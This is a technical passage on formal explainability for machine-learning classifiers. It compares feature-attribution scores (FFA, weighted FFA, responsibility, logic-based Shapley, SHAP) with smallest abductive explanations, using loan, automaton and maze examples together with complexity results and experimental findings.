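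It refuses a 22-year-old who wants to buy real estate and has a credit score of 0 and a balance of 50,000. Fixing the age makes every condition except the third fail, and also fixing either the credit score or the balance makes the third fail too. If age can vary, the other three features must all stay fixed. The AXps are {age, credit}, {age, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}.

Suppose the lender switches to a simpler rule, (age < 20 and bank balance > 25,000) or (bank balance > 100,000 and credit score > 700). It still refuses this applicant, but only the first two AXps remain. Age is in the same two AXps as before, so minimal monotonicity requires its score to stay the same. The plain count satisfies this, since it is 2 both times. FFA violates it, because age's share rises from 2/3 to 1 only because an AXp that didn't include age was removed.

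*Efficiency* fixes the sum of the scores. Holler-Packel scores must add up to the combined length of all the AXps, which is 4 for the approved loan. Deegan-Packel scores must add up to the number of AXps, which is 3. By the first two uniqueness theorems, each index is the only score that satisfies minimal monotonicity, symmetry, null feature and its own version of efficiency.

The loan shows how the proof works. If a decision's only AXp were {age, purpose}, the null feature axiom would give credit and bank a score of 0, and symmetry would give age and purpose equal scores. Efficiency sets the total at 2 for the Holler-Packel index and 1 for the Deegan-Packel index, so age and purpose would each score 1 on the first and 1/2 on the second. In the actual loan, age is still in that AXp and no other, so by monotonicity it keeps its score. The general proof extends this argument from few AXps to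 many, and any features in every AXp share the rest of the total equally.

The two indices therefore differ only because they require the scores to add up to different totals, and it's hard to see why an applicant should want a total of 4 rather than 3. In that respect, the theorems replace the choice of an index with the choice of a total, without settling it. Biradar and colleagues don't recommend one index over the others.

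The third theorem, on responsibility, keeps symmetry and null feature but otherwise needs different axioms. *Minimum size monotonicity* requires a feature's score to depend only on the size of the smallest AXp that contains it, and a smaller AXp may never mean a lower score. The score therefore doesn't show how many explanations use the feature. *Unit efficiency* gives a score of 1 to a feature whose only AXp is the feature by itself. *Contraction* says that when several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature may not score more than its parts did in total, and it must score exactly that much if the parts form the smallest AXp for each of them. If the lender merged age and purpose on the form, the merged item would score 1, the sum of the two halves. Merging credit and bank would also give 1, which is less than their combined score of 2.

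### Why percentages that add up to 100 are hard to compare

Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and null feature and also add up to 1 across the features. Many readers would probably expect the scores to add up to 1, so that they can read them as percentages.

The proof uses four features and two decisions. The only AXp of the first decision is {1, 2}, so features 1 and 2 must score 1/2 each. The second decision has the AXps {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Features 1 and 2 are in the same AXps as before, so they must keep their scores of 1/2. By symmetry, features 3 and 4 must also score 1/2 each, which makes the total 2 instead of the required 1.

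Weighted FFA and the logic-based Shapley score do add up to 1, but they are not monotonic. Both give features 1 and 2 a score of 1/2 in the first decision and 1/4 in the second. An applicant who compares percentages with a friend could conclude that credit counted for less in the friend's case, when the friend just had an additional route to approval. The percentages are fine for comparing features within one decision.

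### Sufficient features or possible changes

In the 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues add two requirements that they consider mandatory. Renaming the classes must not change the scores, and a feature must score 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. All four scores meet both.

They also ask what happens if one computes the scores from CXps, which are sometimes easier to find. The approved applicant's CXps are {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}. With these, credit and bank have an FFA of 1 and age and purpose have 1/2, whereas all four tied with AXps. Credit and age had different responsibility scores with AXps, but with CXps every feature scores 1/3. Weighted FFA is the same either way for this loan, but it can differ in other cases. For the classifier $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4))$ with every feature true, the weighted FFA is 5/12 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2 with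 AXps, but 1/3 for both with CXps.

Only the Shapley score and the related Banzhaf index are certain to stay the same. This is because, if the features are fixed one at a time in any order and then released in reverse order, the feature whose fixing first guaranteed the decision is also the one whose release first allows the decision to change.

Chockler and Halpern's original idea of responsibility corresponds to the version with CXps. Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5. Any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, six voters would have to switch to reverse the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. The version with AXps gives 1/6 in both cases, because it always takes six votes to guarantee a win. It therefore measures how many other features are needed along with a given feature to secure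 the decision, not how close the decision was.

### Why these researchers reject SHAP

SHAP, the most popular scoring tool, uses the same Shapley formula for a different game. The value of a set of features $S$ is the model's average output over the inputs that agree with the actual instance on $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbf{E}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big].$$

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that there would be a problem even if the tool computed these averages exactly instead of sampling. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score and can outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can score 0.

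Létoffé and colleagues give a small decision tree where all of this happens together. Features 1 and 2 are 0 or 1, feature 3 is 0, 1 or 2, and the instance is (1, 1, 2). If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 0 except at two points, both with feature 3 below 2. The output is 4 at the point where feature 2 is 0, and 7 at the point where feature 2 is 1. Feature 1 guarantees the output of 1 by itself, and it is the only relevant feature.

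Its SHAP score is a weighted average of how much the expected output moves when one fixes it:

| Features already fixed | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

The changes cancel out, so the score is 0. The irrelevant features 2 and 3 score 1/12 and −1/2. The logic-based Shapley score gives 1 to feature 1 and 0 to the others.

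The problem arises partly because the calculation treats class names as quantities. Swapping the labels 4 and 7 doesn't change which inputs get the output 1, but it raises the score of feature 1 from 0 to 1/12 and lowers that of feature 2 from 1/12 to −1/12. Replacing the output with 1 for "same decision" and 0 for "different decision" fixes this. Létoffé and colleagues found in 2024 that even after this change, irrelevant features can still have nonzero scores.

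*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) generalises the counterexample, proving that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases for models whose output varies continuously. In another decision tree, from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. The paper argues that this feature plays no role in producing or changing the prediction, so its score can't be defended by reading the sign as a push in the other direction.

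### What SHAP measures instead

The case for SHAP is that it measures how features affect the output rather than which features guarantee it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which introduced a method for computing exact SHAP scores on tree models, defines a feature's score as the effect on the output of observing its value, averaged over all orders in which the features can be observed. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, and the paper reports that they agreed with human intuition in every scenario tested.

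The refused applicant from the first loan example shows that the two questions can have different answers. Age is irrelevant to that refusal, yet if we treat each of the rule's four conditions as a yes/no feature with even odds, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, age has a SHAP score of 11/192, or about 0.06, towards approval. This score is a sensible answer to a question about expectations, because someone who learns only that an applicant is over 20 should think approval a little more likely, but it is a bad answer for an applicant who wants to know what led to the refusal.

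But I don't think the defence rescues every use of SHAP. It works only for outputs that can be meaningfully averaged, such as a price or a probability, and it doesn't help a reader who takes a 0 to mean that a feature had no effect. In the decision tree, feature 1 moved the average every time. Still, the critics' own test is based on the idea that importance means taking part in a guarantee, and people who use SHAP to study a model's general tendencies may not want that. Létoffé and colleagues go further and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

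### How much the scores differ in practice

Yu and colleagues measured the disagreement on 11 standard data sets with between 8 and 15 or so features. They trained boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and computed exact FFA for every test case. They then ranked the features by FFA and by the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The averages for five of the data sets were:

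| Data set (number of features) | LIME and FFA | SHAP and FFA |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit (14) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Recidivism (15) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Adult income (12) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Compas (11) | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Lending (9) | −0.36 | −0.39 |

Across the 11 data sets, tau ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. The rankings were therefore close to unrelated on most of the data, and on the lending data they tended to run in opposite orders. In the income example, both tools gave weight to the person's family relationship, which is in neither AXp, and neither ranked education as the most important feature, as FFA did.

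Yu and colleagues describe the LIME and SHAP scores as "quite erroneous", but the experiment measures only how far they are from FFA, so it can't show which ranking is right. Their conclusion is more careful and applies "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure". Someone who thinks SHAP is the better measure could read the same table as a list of FFA's errors. Taking absolute values also affects the rankings, because a feature that SHAP scores as strongly against the decision then ranks as high as one it scores as strongly for it.

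Létoffé and colleagues made a similar comparison with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the logic-based Shapley score. They gave it the same samples that SHAP had drawn, so different data can't explain the gap between the two tools' scores. They measured how well the rankings agreed using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data, between 0.3 and 0.4 for logistic regression on the income data, below 0.1 for boosted trees on one of the larger data sets, and 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They see "essentially no correlation" in these results. That description fits the digits result but not the iris result, although agreement is easier on the iris data because there are only four features to rank.

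### Choosing an index

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, concludes that no single index is best. It attributes the failures of SHAP to the game, not to the Shapley formula, and advises people to decide what they want to explain before choosing a formula. The guide compares the Shapley and Banzhaf indices with two others. It doesn't cover FFA or responsibility, but most of its advice applies to them too.

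The first step is to decide what counts as a player. Single features make sense if each means something to the reader. If several columns describe the same thing, it may be better to treat them as one player, which will change the scores. Suppose the lender treats age and purpose as a single item, "young person's education loan". The approved applicant then has three players that can each guarantee approval alone, so each has a Shapley score of 1/3. Credit's score has dropped from 5/12 and the pair's combined score has doubled from 2/12, although the rule and the applicant are the same. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores across different groupings.

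The Owen value is a compromise that first divides the total score between groups and then within each group. It gives credit and bank 1/3 each, and age and purpose 1/6 each. The guide's example is fraud detection, where an unexpected location, a foreign internet address and a VPN all point to a suspicious login. Treating these signals as one player shows how much they matter together, while the Owen value also divides that amount among them.

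One can also ask how many features must be fixed to guarantee the decision, regardless of which ones. For the approved loan, fixing one randomly chosen feature guarantees approval half of the time, and fixing any two always does. Some applicants might find this count more useful than a ranking of features.

The choice of index also depends on which properties matter for the use at hand. If people will act on individual features, Naudot and colleagues suggest the counterfactual index, which measures the effect of removing one feature while keeping all the others. In the game of guarantees, it is 1 for necessary features and 0 for the rest. For the refused applicant, it gives 1 each to purpose, credit and bank, the only features that could have reversed the decision on their own. But it gives every feature 0 for the approved applicant, because the lender would still have approved the loan after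 any single change. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices always give at least one feature a positive score when, as here, adding features to a set can never break a guarantee.

Their last piece of advice is to check whether a different score would change the ranking. For the approved loan, none of the four scores ranks age above credit, although FFA ties them. For the 22-year-old whom the second lender refused under its original rule, FFA and responsibility tie age, credit and bank for first place. Weighted FFA ranks age first, with 1/3 against 5/18 each for credit and bank, and the Shapley score widens the gap, with 5/12 against 1/4 each. A lender that tells this applicant "your age mattered most" is relying on a choice of formula, and the applicant cannot know that.

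## Can all the explanations be found, and what if they cannot?

A feature's FFA is the share of a decision's AXps that contain it, so the obvious way to compute it is to list all the AXps. For the approved loan, this takes a minute by hand. For a model with 100 features, it can take a computer hours, and some lists are too long for any computer to complete.

### Listing explanations by duality

The standard method adapts MARCO, an algorithm for finding which requirements in an over-constrained problem clash. It collects AXps and CXps together and uses each kind to search for the other. One kind is the target. With CXps as the target, each round has these steps:

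1. Find a minimal set of features that overlaps with every AXp found so far and contains none of the CXps found so far. If there isn't one, stop.
2. Test whether changing the features in this set can alter the decision.
3. If it can, the set is a CXp. Record it.
4. If it can't, the other features guarantee the decision, so they contain an AXp. Extract it by deletion and record it.

A set that passes the test has no unnecessary features, because any smaller set would miss one of the known AXps. Step 1 uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes/no values that satisfy a list of conditions. Each known AXp adds the condition that the set must include at least one of its features, and each known CXp adds the condition that the set must leave out at least one of its features.

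Cuartas Granada and colleagues work through the method on an automaton that rejects the word *accc*. The only four-letter words it accepts are *bccc*, *bcda*, *abcd* and those of the form *ab?e*, where *?* is any letter from *c* to *z*.

| Round | Positions to change | Can the word become acceptable? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | AXp {1, 4} |
| 2 | {1} | yes, *bccc* | CXp {1} |
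| 3 | {4} | no | AXp {1, 2} |
| 4 | {2, 4} | yes, *abcd* | CXp {2, 4} |

In round 1 there are no AXps to overlap with, so the candidate is the empty set. Changing no letters leaves the result the same, so deletion then reduces the full word to positions 1 and 4. These form a valid AXp because every acceptable word that starts with *a* ends in *d* or *e*. In round 3, changing only the last letter can't make the word acceptable, since no acceptable word starts with *ac*. After round 4, any set that overlaps with both AXps contains either position 1 or both 2 and 4, so the search ends.

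Position 1 is in both AXps, so its FFA is 1. Positions 2 and 4 are each in one AXp and have an FFA of 0.5. Position 3 is in neither and has an FFA of 0.

Every round except the last adds exactly one new explanation, so a complete run takes one more round than the total number of AXps and CXps. For the earlier classifier with 20 pairs of features, that is over a million rounds, whether the target is AXps or CXps.

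### How hard it is to compute FFA

A feature's FFA is above 0 exactly when the feature is relevant. Yu and colleagues use this to show that deciding whether an FFA exceeds a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding relevance. For classifiers made of "and" conditions joined by "or", like the lender's rule, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, the same level of difficulty as finding a smallest explanation for a random forest.

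Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing FFA is #P-hard even from a complete list of CXps, and even if every CXp has only two features. Problems in the class #P involve counting solutions, and theorists usually take #P-hardness as stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

Two-feature CXps form a network in which the features are points and each CXp is a line. The AXps are the minimal sets of points that touch every line, and counting these sets is a known #P-complete problem. This count can be calculated from an FFA score. Suppose a network has $N$ such sets, and a new point is added and joined to every old point. Each minimal set that includes the new point consists of that point and one of the $N$ old sets. A minimal set without it must include every old point, so there is only one. The new point therefore has an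 FFA of $N/(N+1)$, so a score of 0.99 would mean that the old network has 99 sets.

Even a simple automaton's decision can have exponentially many AXps, for the same reason as in the example with pairs. Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe an automaton that accepts a 26-letter word if it has *ab* in the first two places, or *cd* in the next two, and so on up to *yz*. It rejects the alphabet written in capitals. This decision has 13 CXps, one for each pair of letters, and therefore $2^{13}$, or 8,192, AXps.

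Computing a feature's FFA takes only two counts, the number of AXps and the number that contain the feature, so the AXps don't have to be listed. The decision tree for lending data in the first section had nearly half a quadrillion AXps for a typical decision. Listing them at a million per second would take more than 14 years, so the researchers must have counted them without listing them. Symmetry can also simplify the counting. In the earlier linear model with 1,000 features, every AXp contains the first feature and 250 of the other 999, so the first has an FFA of 1 and each of the others has about 0.25. But no method is fast in every case unless counting problems of this kind turn out to be easy.

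### How far listing gets with automata

A single AXp of an automaton's decision is cheap, because the time grows only in proportion to the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the square of the word's length. To see whether complete lists were feasible too, Cuartas Granada and colleagues tried four families of problems with a limit of 600 seconds per run:

- network traffic, checked against 98 patterns by an automaton with 30,590 states
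- random automata that look for short patterns in words of 100 to 1,000 letters
- 810 DNA sequences, each with a known motif
- paths through 861 mazes, from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 cells, where the automaton accepts a path if it reaches the exit without hitting a wall.

The runs that finished took about 20 seconds on average. Starting with all the single-letter CXps helped a lot on the network traffic data. They are easy to find because each letter can be tested separately.

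About 1,000 maze runs hit the time limit. The appendix describes five rejected paths per maze, so this would be nearly a quarter of the rejected paths. Rejected words were also difficult for the random automata. In the runs that timed out, the program had found about 52,000 AXps on average when it targeted AXps, so the first section's averages of 50 AXps and 255 CXps per decision evidently exclude these runs. When it targeted CXps, it had found only 254 AXps and one CXp. This is probably because a candidate AXp needs only one test, while extracting an AXp by deletion from a 1,000-letter word can take 1,000 tests.

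The same approach works for rules about sequences of events. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, treat each event at each moment as a yes/no feature. One of their rules requires a robot to charge immediately after its battery runs low. If the log ends with a low battery, that one entry is an AXp for the violation, whatever happened earlier. Their program also uses a logic solver to list AXps and CXps, and they tested it on real event logs.

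### Stopping early

One can stop the algorithm at any time and compute FFA from the AXps found so far. Yu and colleagues recommend targeting CXps for this, even though FFA requires AXps. When the algorithm targets AXps, each candidate has to overlap with every CXp, and the algorithm may have to collect many CXps before a candidate passes the test. When it targets CXps, the early candidates are too small to change the decision, and each failed candidate produces an AXp. For *accc*, targeting CXps produces the AXps in rounds 1 and 3, while targeting AXps with the same deletion order produces them in rounds 3 and 4.

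They tested this on boosted trees that classify small images, with 15 images from each of three sets. They shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels so that they could also compute the exact FFA. The agreement with the exact ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, rose as follows:

| Images | After 10 s | After 120 s | After 1,200 s | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
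| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

On the digits 1 and 3, SHAP took less than a second per image to rank the pixels about as well, by FFA's own standard, as ten seconds of listing explanations did. The estimated FFA values themselves were closer, with an average error of 0.027 per pixel on those digits after 1,200 seconds.

The exact FFA could not be computed for the original 28 by 28 pixel images, so shorter runs were compared with a two-hour run. On the digits 1 and 3, tau rose from 0.44 after ten seconds to 0.87 after an hour. This is weaker evidence than agreement with the exact FFA, because the two-hour list includes the explanations found in the first hour. It shows that the ranking was stabilising, but the values may have been converging on the wrong ones.

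The later anytime method starts with CXps as the target and then switches to AXps. It switches when, over the last 50 explanations of each kind, the AXps are on average at least twice as long as the CXps, or when the size of a new CXp is within one feature of the recent average. The first condition is used because extracting a long AXp requires many proofs that no change to the free features can alter the decision, whereas extracting a CXp mostly requires finding examples where a change does alter it, which is usually easier. The solver keeps everything it has learned when the target changes.

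In tests on 75 small images and short texts, a full list took an average of 3,255 seconds when targeting AXps, 19,312 when targeting CXps and 3,510 with the switch. Starting with CXps gave better estimates only for roughly the first 4 per cent of the longest run, and for even less time when judged on ranking alone. This early advantage is surprising because targeting AXps directly found more of them throughout, but those AXps were too similar to each other to give good early estimates.

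### Are the early explanations a fair sample?

The first 1,000 AXps the algorithm finds are not a random sample of the full list. If they were, each estimated FFA would be within about 3 percentage points of the true value 19 times out of 20. When the algorithm targets CXps, each new AXp leaves out at least one feature of every earlier AXp, which makes the AXps varied but not necessarily representative of the full list.

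In the example with 20 pairs, each AXp contains either $a_i$ or $b_i$ from every pair, and by symmetry every feature has an FFA of 0.5. Suppose the solver tries the smallest candidates first and deletion always tests the $a$'s before the $b$'s. The first AXp then consists of all the $b$'s, the next 20 each replace one $b$ with its partner, the next 190 replace two, and so on. After 21 AXps, the estimates are 0.95 for each $b$ and 0.05 for each $a$. Even after 21,700 AXps, they are 0.77 and 0.23, so a user would wrongly conclude that half of the features matter much more than the other half.

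Shuffling the order of deletion would probably fix this example, but in general it doesn't produce a fair sample, in which each explanation appears equally often. For the approved loan, deletion in a random order ends with {credit} 5 times out of 12, {bank} 5 times out of 12, and {age, purpose} 2 times out of 12.

Yu and colleagues leave open whether the estimates converge quickly in general. Even before the list of explanations is complete, a feature that has appeared in one AXp is certainly relevant, and a feature that forms a CXp by itself is in every AXp, so its FFA is exactly 1. But an estimate of 0 does not show until then that a feature is irrelevant.

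### Sampling for the logic-based Shapley score

The logic-based Shapley score is better suited to sampling, because its definition involves random orders. Létoffé and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm to compute it exactly. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) studies the complexity of this kind of score.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) estimates each feature's score with a method from Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009). The method puts the features in a random order and fixes them one at a time until the fixed features guarantee the decision. The last feature fixed gets a point. If the order is age, bank, purpose, credit, the approved applicant's bank balance gets the point. After many random orders, each feature's estimated score is its share of the points, and the bank balance's score approaches 5/12.

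Each order is drawn independently at random, so the method has an error bound, which early stopping lacks. The user chooses a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its estimate is always 0, but a relevant feature can also get 0 by chance.

The drawback is the number of tests. The experiments used a margin of 0.0015 and a risk of 1.5 per cent, which by the usual approximation requires up to about 660,000 orders. For an image with 784 pixels, even an efficient search needs about ten tests per order to find the pixel that completes the guarantee. At a hundredth of a second per test, one image would take 18 hours. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé's tool, nuSHAP, therefore tests a dataset instead of the model.

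### Explanations from a dataset

A dataset-based AXp is a minimal set of features such that every dataset row matching the instance on those features has the same decision as the instance. The rows can be training data or a sample of the model's outputs, so finding a dataset-based AXp doesn't require access to the model's internals.

In *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez show that all the CXps can be found in polynomial time in this setting. Each row with a different decision differs from the instance on some set of features, and changing those features to the row's values changes the decision. The minimal sets among these are the CXps, so there can't be more CXps than rows. Finding one AXp also takes polynomial time, but finding a smallest AXp is still NP-hard, and there can still be exponentially many AXps.

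However, these dataset-based explanations may not hold for the model. In one of their examples, the instance is (1, 1, 1, 1) with decision 1, and the rows with decision 0 are (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The dataset-based AXps are {1} and {2, 4}. The set {2, 4} qualifies because no row with decision 0 has a 1 for both features. But a decision tree trained on the data uses only feature 1, so fixing features 2 and 4 does not guarantee the tree's decision. Features 1, 2 and 4 each have an FFA of 0.5 when it is computed from the data, but when it is computed from the tree, feature 1 has an FFA of 1 and the others have 0.

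The Shapley score has the same problem. When it is computed from the data, features 2 and 4 each score 1/6, although they are irrelevant to the tree. The claim in *The Explanation Game* that nuSHAP is "guaranteed not to mislead" is therefore true only of the dataset. Numerical columns need particular care because if no other applicant has a balance of exactly 60,000, the balance alone counts as an explanation, even if the model ignores it. Grouping similar values reduces this problem.

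nuSHAP took an average of 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per decision on tabular data. On handwritten digits, it took 49 seconds, compared with 281 seconds for SHAP.

### What is practical in 2026

The experiments used different computers and data, so their times are only a rough guide:

| Model | Size | What the experiments achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 to 16 features | exact FFA within a second |
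| Boosted trees | 8 to 15 features | exact FFA for every test case |
| Boosted trees | 100 pixels, or short texts | exact FFA in about an hour on average, at worst about 8 hours |
| Boosted trees | 784 pixels | estimates only |
| Finite automata | 10 to 2,500 states | usually a full list, in about 20 seconds |
| Any model, through a dataset | 10 to 250 features, up to a million rows or so | one AXp or a smallest one in about a minute, once the CXps are known |

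Listing every AXp is not realistic for large neural networks. *FAME* (2026) computes a single explanation from bounds on the network's possible outputs. These bounds may be wider than the true range, so the explanation may include features it doesn't need, but it still guarantees the decision. Anyone who wants scores for such a network will probably have to use a dataset.

Finding a smallest explanation usually takes much less computation than listing them all. The search can stop as soon as the known CXps rule out anything shorter, while a full list requires every explanation of both kinds. With the 20 pairs, finding a smallest AXp takes at most 21 rounds, while a full list takes more than a million.

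The gap is narrower for datasets, because most of the time is spent finding the CXps. Across 30 datasets, finding all the CXps took up to 31,176 seconds (nearly nine hours), though only seven datasets needed more than 250 seconds. After that, finding a smallest AXp took at most 67 seconds, and listing the first 10,000 AXps took at most 139 seconds. But the program lists AXps from smallest to largest, so an FFA computed from those 10,000 would favour features that occur in short explanations.

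## When do the smallest explanation and the scores disagree, and what does each leave out?

Even with a complete list of AXps, a smallest explanation and a score can point to different features. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give an example with a list short enough to check by hand.

### A rejected path through a maze

The example is a 13-step path through a maze like those in their experiments, with one symbol per step, and the automaton rejects it. The features are the 13 steps, and the rejection has eight AXps:

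{13}, {7, 11}, {8, 9}, {8, 10}, {8, 11}, {9, 11}, {10, 11} and {11, 12}.

Step 13, the last step, is a move right, and every 13-step path that ends this way fails, so {13} is the only smallest explanation. But step 13 is in one of the eight AXps, while step 11, a move up, is in five. Cuartas Granada and colleagues call step 11 the most important for the rejection, and comment that going up is a bad decision with only two moves left.

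They compute only FFA. Applying the other formulas to the same eight AXps gives:

| Step | FFA | Weighted FFA | Responsibility | Logic-based Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.407 |
| 11 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.157 |
| 9 and 10, each | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.074 |
| 7 and 12, each | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| 1 to 6, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

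Step 11 has the highest FFA because it forms an explanation with any one of five other steps. Step 13 is an explanation by itself, so it appears in no others and its FFA is low. Weighted FFA gives step 13 twice as much credit for {13} as it gives step 11 for each pair, but step 11 is in five pairs and still scores higher. Responsibility and the Shapley score rank step 13 first.

The path can be repaired by changing the steps in any one of three CXps: {8, 11, 13}, {9, 10, 11, 13} or {7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13}. All three contain step 13, so the path would still fail however the first twelve steps were changed. Yet FFA ranks step 13, the only step that every repair has to change, joint last among the relevant steps.

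A reader who sees only {13} can work out that the last step has to change, because every CXp shares a feature with every AXp. Changing only that step isn't enough, because steps 8 and 11 guarantee the rejection by themselves. The shortest repair changes three steps, but the same reader may well conclude that changing the last one is enough.

Counting CXps instead of AXps would put step 13 first, with an FFA of 1. Steps 8 to 11 would tie at 2/3, and steps 7 and 12 would get 1/3. So step 13 ranks low because the score counts AXps, the sufficient sets, and a user who wants to fix the path probably cares more about the count of CXps.

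All these results assume that a path has exactly 13 steps. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also consider explanations that allow a longer string in place of each free symbol, and this can change which sets are valid. The automaton that rejected *accc* also rejects *ceccd*. If each free letter stands for one letter, the *e* in second place guarantees the rejection. If a free letter can stand for several, the *e* is not enough, because *abeeee* fits the pattern and the automaton accepts it. The explanation must then also include the *c* that follows the *e*.

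### Where the two have to agree

A feature with an FFA of 1 is in every AXp, so it is in every smallest one, and a feature with an FFA of 0 is in none. Between these extremes, FFA doesn't determine whether a feature belongs to a smallest explanation.

Létoffé and colleagues give an example with the AXps {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Feature 1 has an FFA of 1/3 and features 2 to 5 have 2/3 each, although feature 1 is sufficient for the decision alone and each of the others is sufficient only in combination with four more features. They consider it apparent that feature 1 should rank first. Weighted FFA ranks it first, with 1/3 against 2/15 for each of features 2 to 5. They say that simple cases where weighted FFA clearly goes wrong are harder to find, but the maze is one by their own standard.

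The logic-based Shapley score can't go wrong in this way. It depends on how often a feature completes the guarantee when features are fixed in random order. In any order where step 11 completes the guarantee, step 13 must come later, because otherwise the guarantee would already have been complete. If the two steps swap places, the steps before step 13 still guarantee nothing, so step 13 completes the guarantee. Step 13 therefore completes it in at least as many orders as step 11. Step 13 also completes it whenever it comes first, which step 11 never does, so step 13 scores higher. The same argument shows that any feature that is an AXp by itself outranks every feature that needs others to complete the guarantee.

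When the smallest explanation has two or more features, even the Shapley score can be higher for a feature outside it than for those in it. In another example from Létoffé and colleagues, one AXp is {1, 8}, and each of the other ten combines feature 2 with two of features 3 to 7. The smallest explanation leaves out feature 2, which is in ten of the eleven AXps. Responsibility is also lower for feature 2 (1/3) than for features 1 and 8 (1/2 each). Létoffé and colleagues think feature 2 is clearly more important, and its Shapley score is higher, at 0.36 against 0.19 for each of the other two.

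Both judgements are plausible, but the first gives priority to the size of explanations and the second to their number. In the first example, one short explanation should count for more than two long ones. In the second, ten explanations of three features should count for more than one of two. The examples don't settle how many two-feature explanations (pairs) are worth one single-feature explanation, and the ranking in the maze depends on that number. Weighted FFA gives a feature as much credit for appearing in two pairs as for being one single-feature explanation. FFA gives it as much for one pair, and under responsibility no number of pairs is enough.

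The scores also separate on real data. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) lists several indices for one person in the Adult income data, a married 35-year-old who works 48 hours a week in sales. The numbers imply eight minimal sets of decisive features, seven with two features and one with three. Education is in four of the eight and comes first by the plain count, the weighted count and the Shapley score. After that the three differ:

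- The plain count has age, marital status and capital gain tied for second place.
- The weighted count drops age to fourth, because one of its three sets is the long one.
- The Shapley score puts capital gain alone in second place.

Responsibility gives the same score to seven of the eight relevant features and a different score only to occupation. Someone who saw just one of the seven smallest sets would see two features, and four of those seven sets leave out education. The paper doesn't recommend one index over the others.

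### What a score per feature leaves out

Suppose one decision has the AXps {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another has {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every feature has an FFA of 0.5 in both. Any other formula that ignores the features' names would also give all four features the same score in both decisions, because the features play the same part within each decision, and swapping the names of features 2 and 3 turns one decision into the other. But the decisions work differently. In the first, fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees the result. In the second, {1, 2} is a CXp, so changing both features can overturn the result.

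High scores can also suggest a reason that doesn't exist. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job and proves it with a payslip or a tax return, or who has a house and proves it with a deed or a mortgage statement. An applicant with all six items has four AXps: {job, payslip}, {job, tax return}, {house, deed} and {house, statement}. The job and the house have an FFA of 0.5 each, and the documents have 0.25 each. The Shapley scores give the same order, with 0.3 each for the job and the house and 0.1 for each document. A user might conclude from either set of scores that the job and the house together explain the approval, but they aren't enough without a document.

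A letter that names the two most important factors would name the job and the house. Together, these don't guarantee approval, because the lender refuses applicants without a document. With ten kinds of asset instead of two, even the top ten features wouldn't guarantee approval. Each of the smallest explanations, such as {job, payslip}, is enough to guarantee it.

In the maze, steps 11 and 8 have the highest FFA, and together they form an AXp. A reader can't tell this from the scores alone and would have to test the pair against the automaton.

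### What a smallest explanation leaves out

Biradar and colleagues start from the opposite weakness, that a user who sees only one explanation can't tell whether a feature outside it played any part. The explanation {13} leaves out both steps 1 to 6, which are irrelevant, and steps 8 and 11, which together would have caused the rejection. The explanation would still be {13} if the last step were the path's only fault, but then one change would repair the path, whereas here it takes three.

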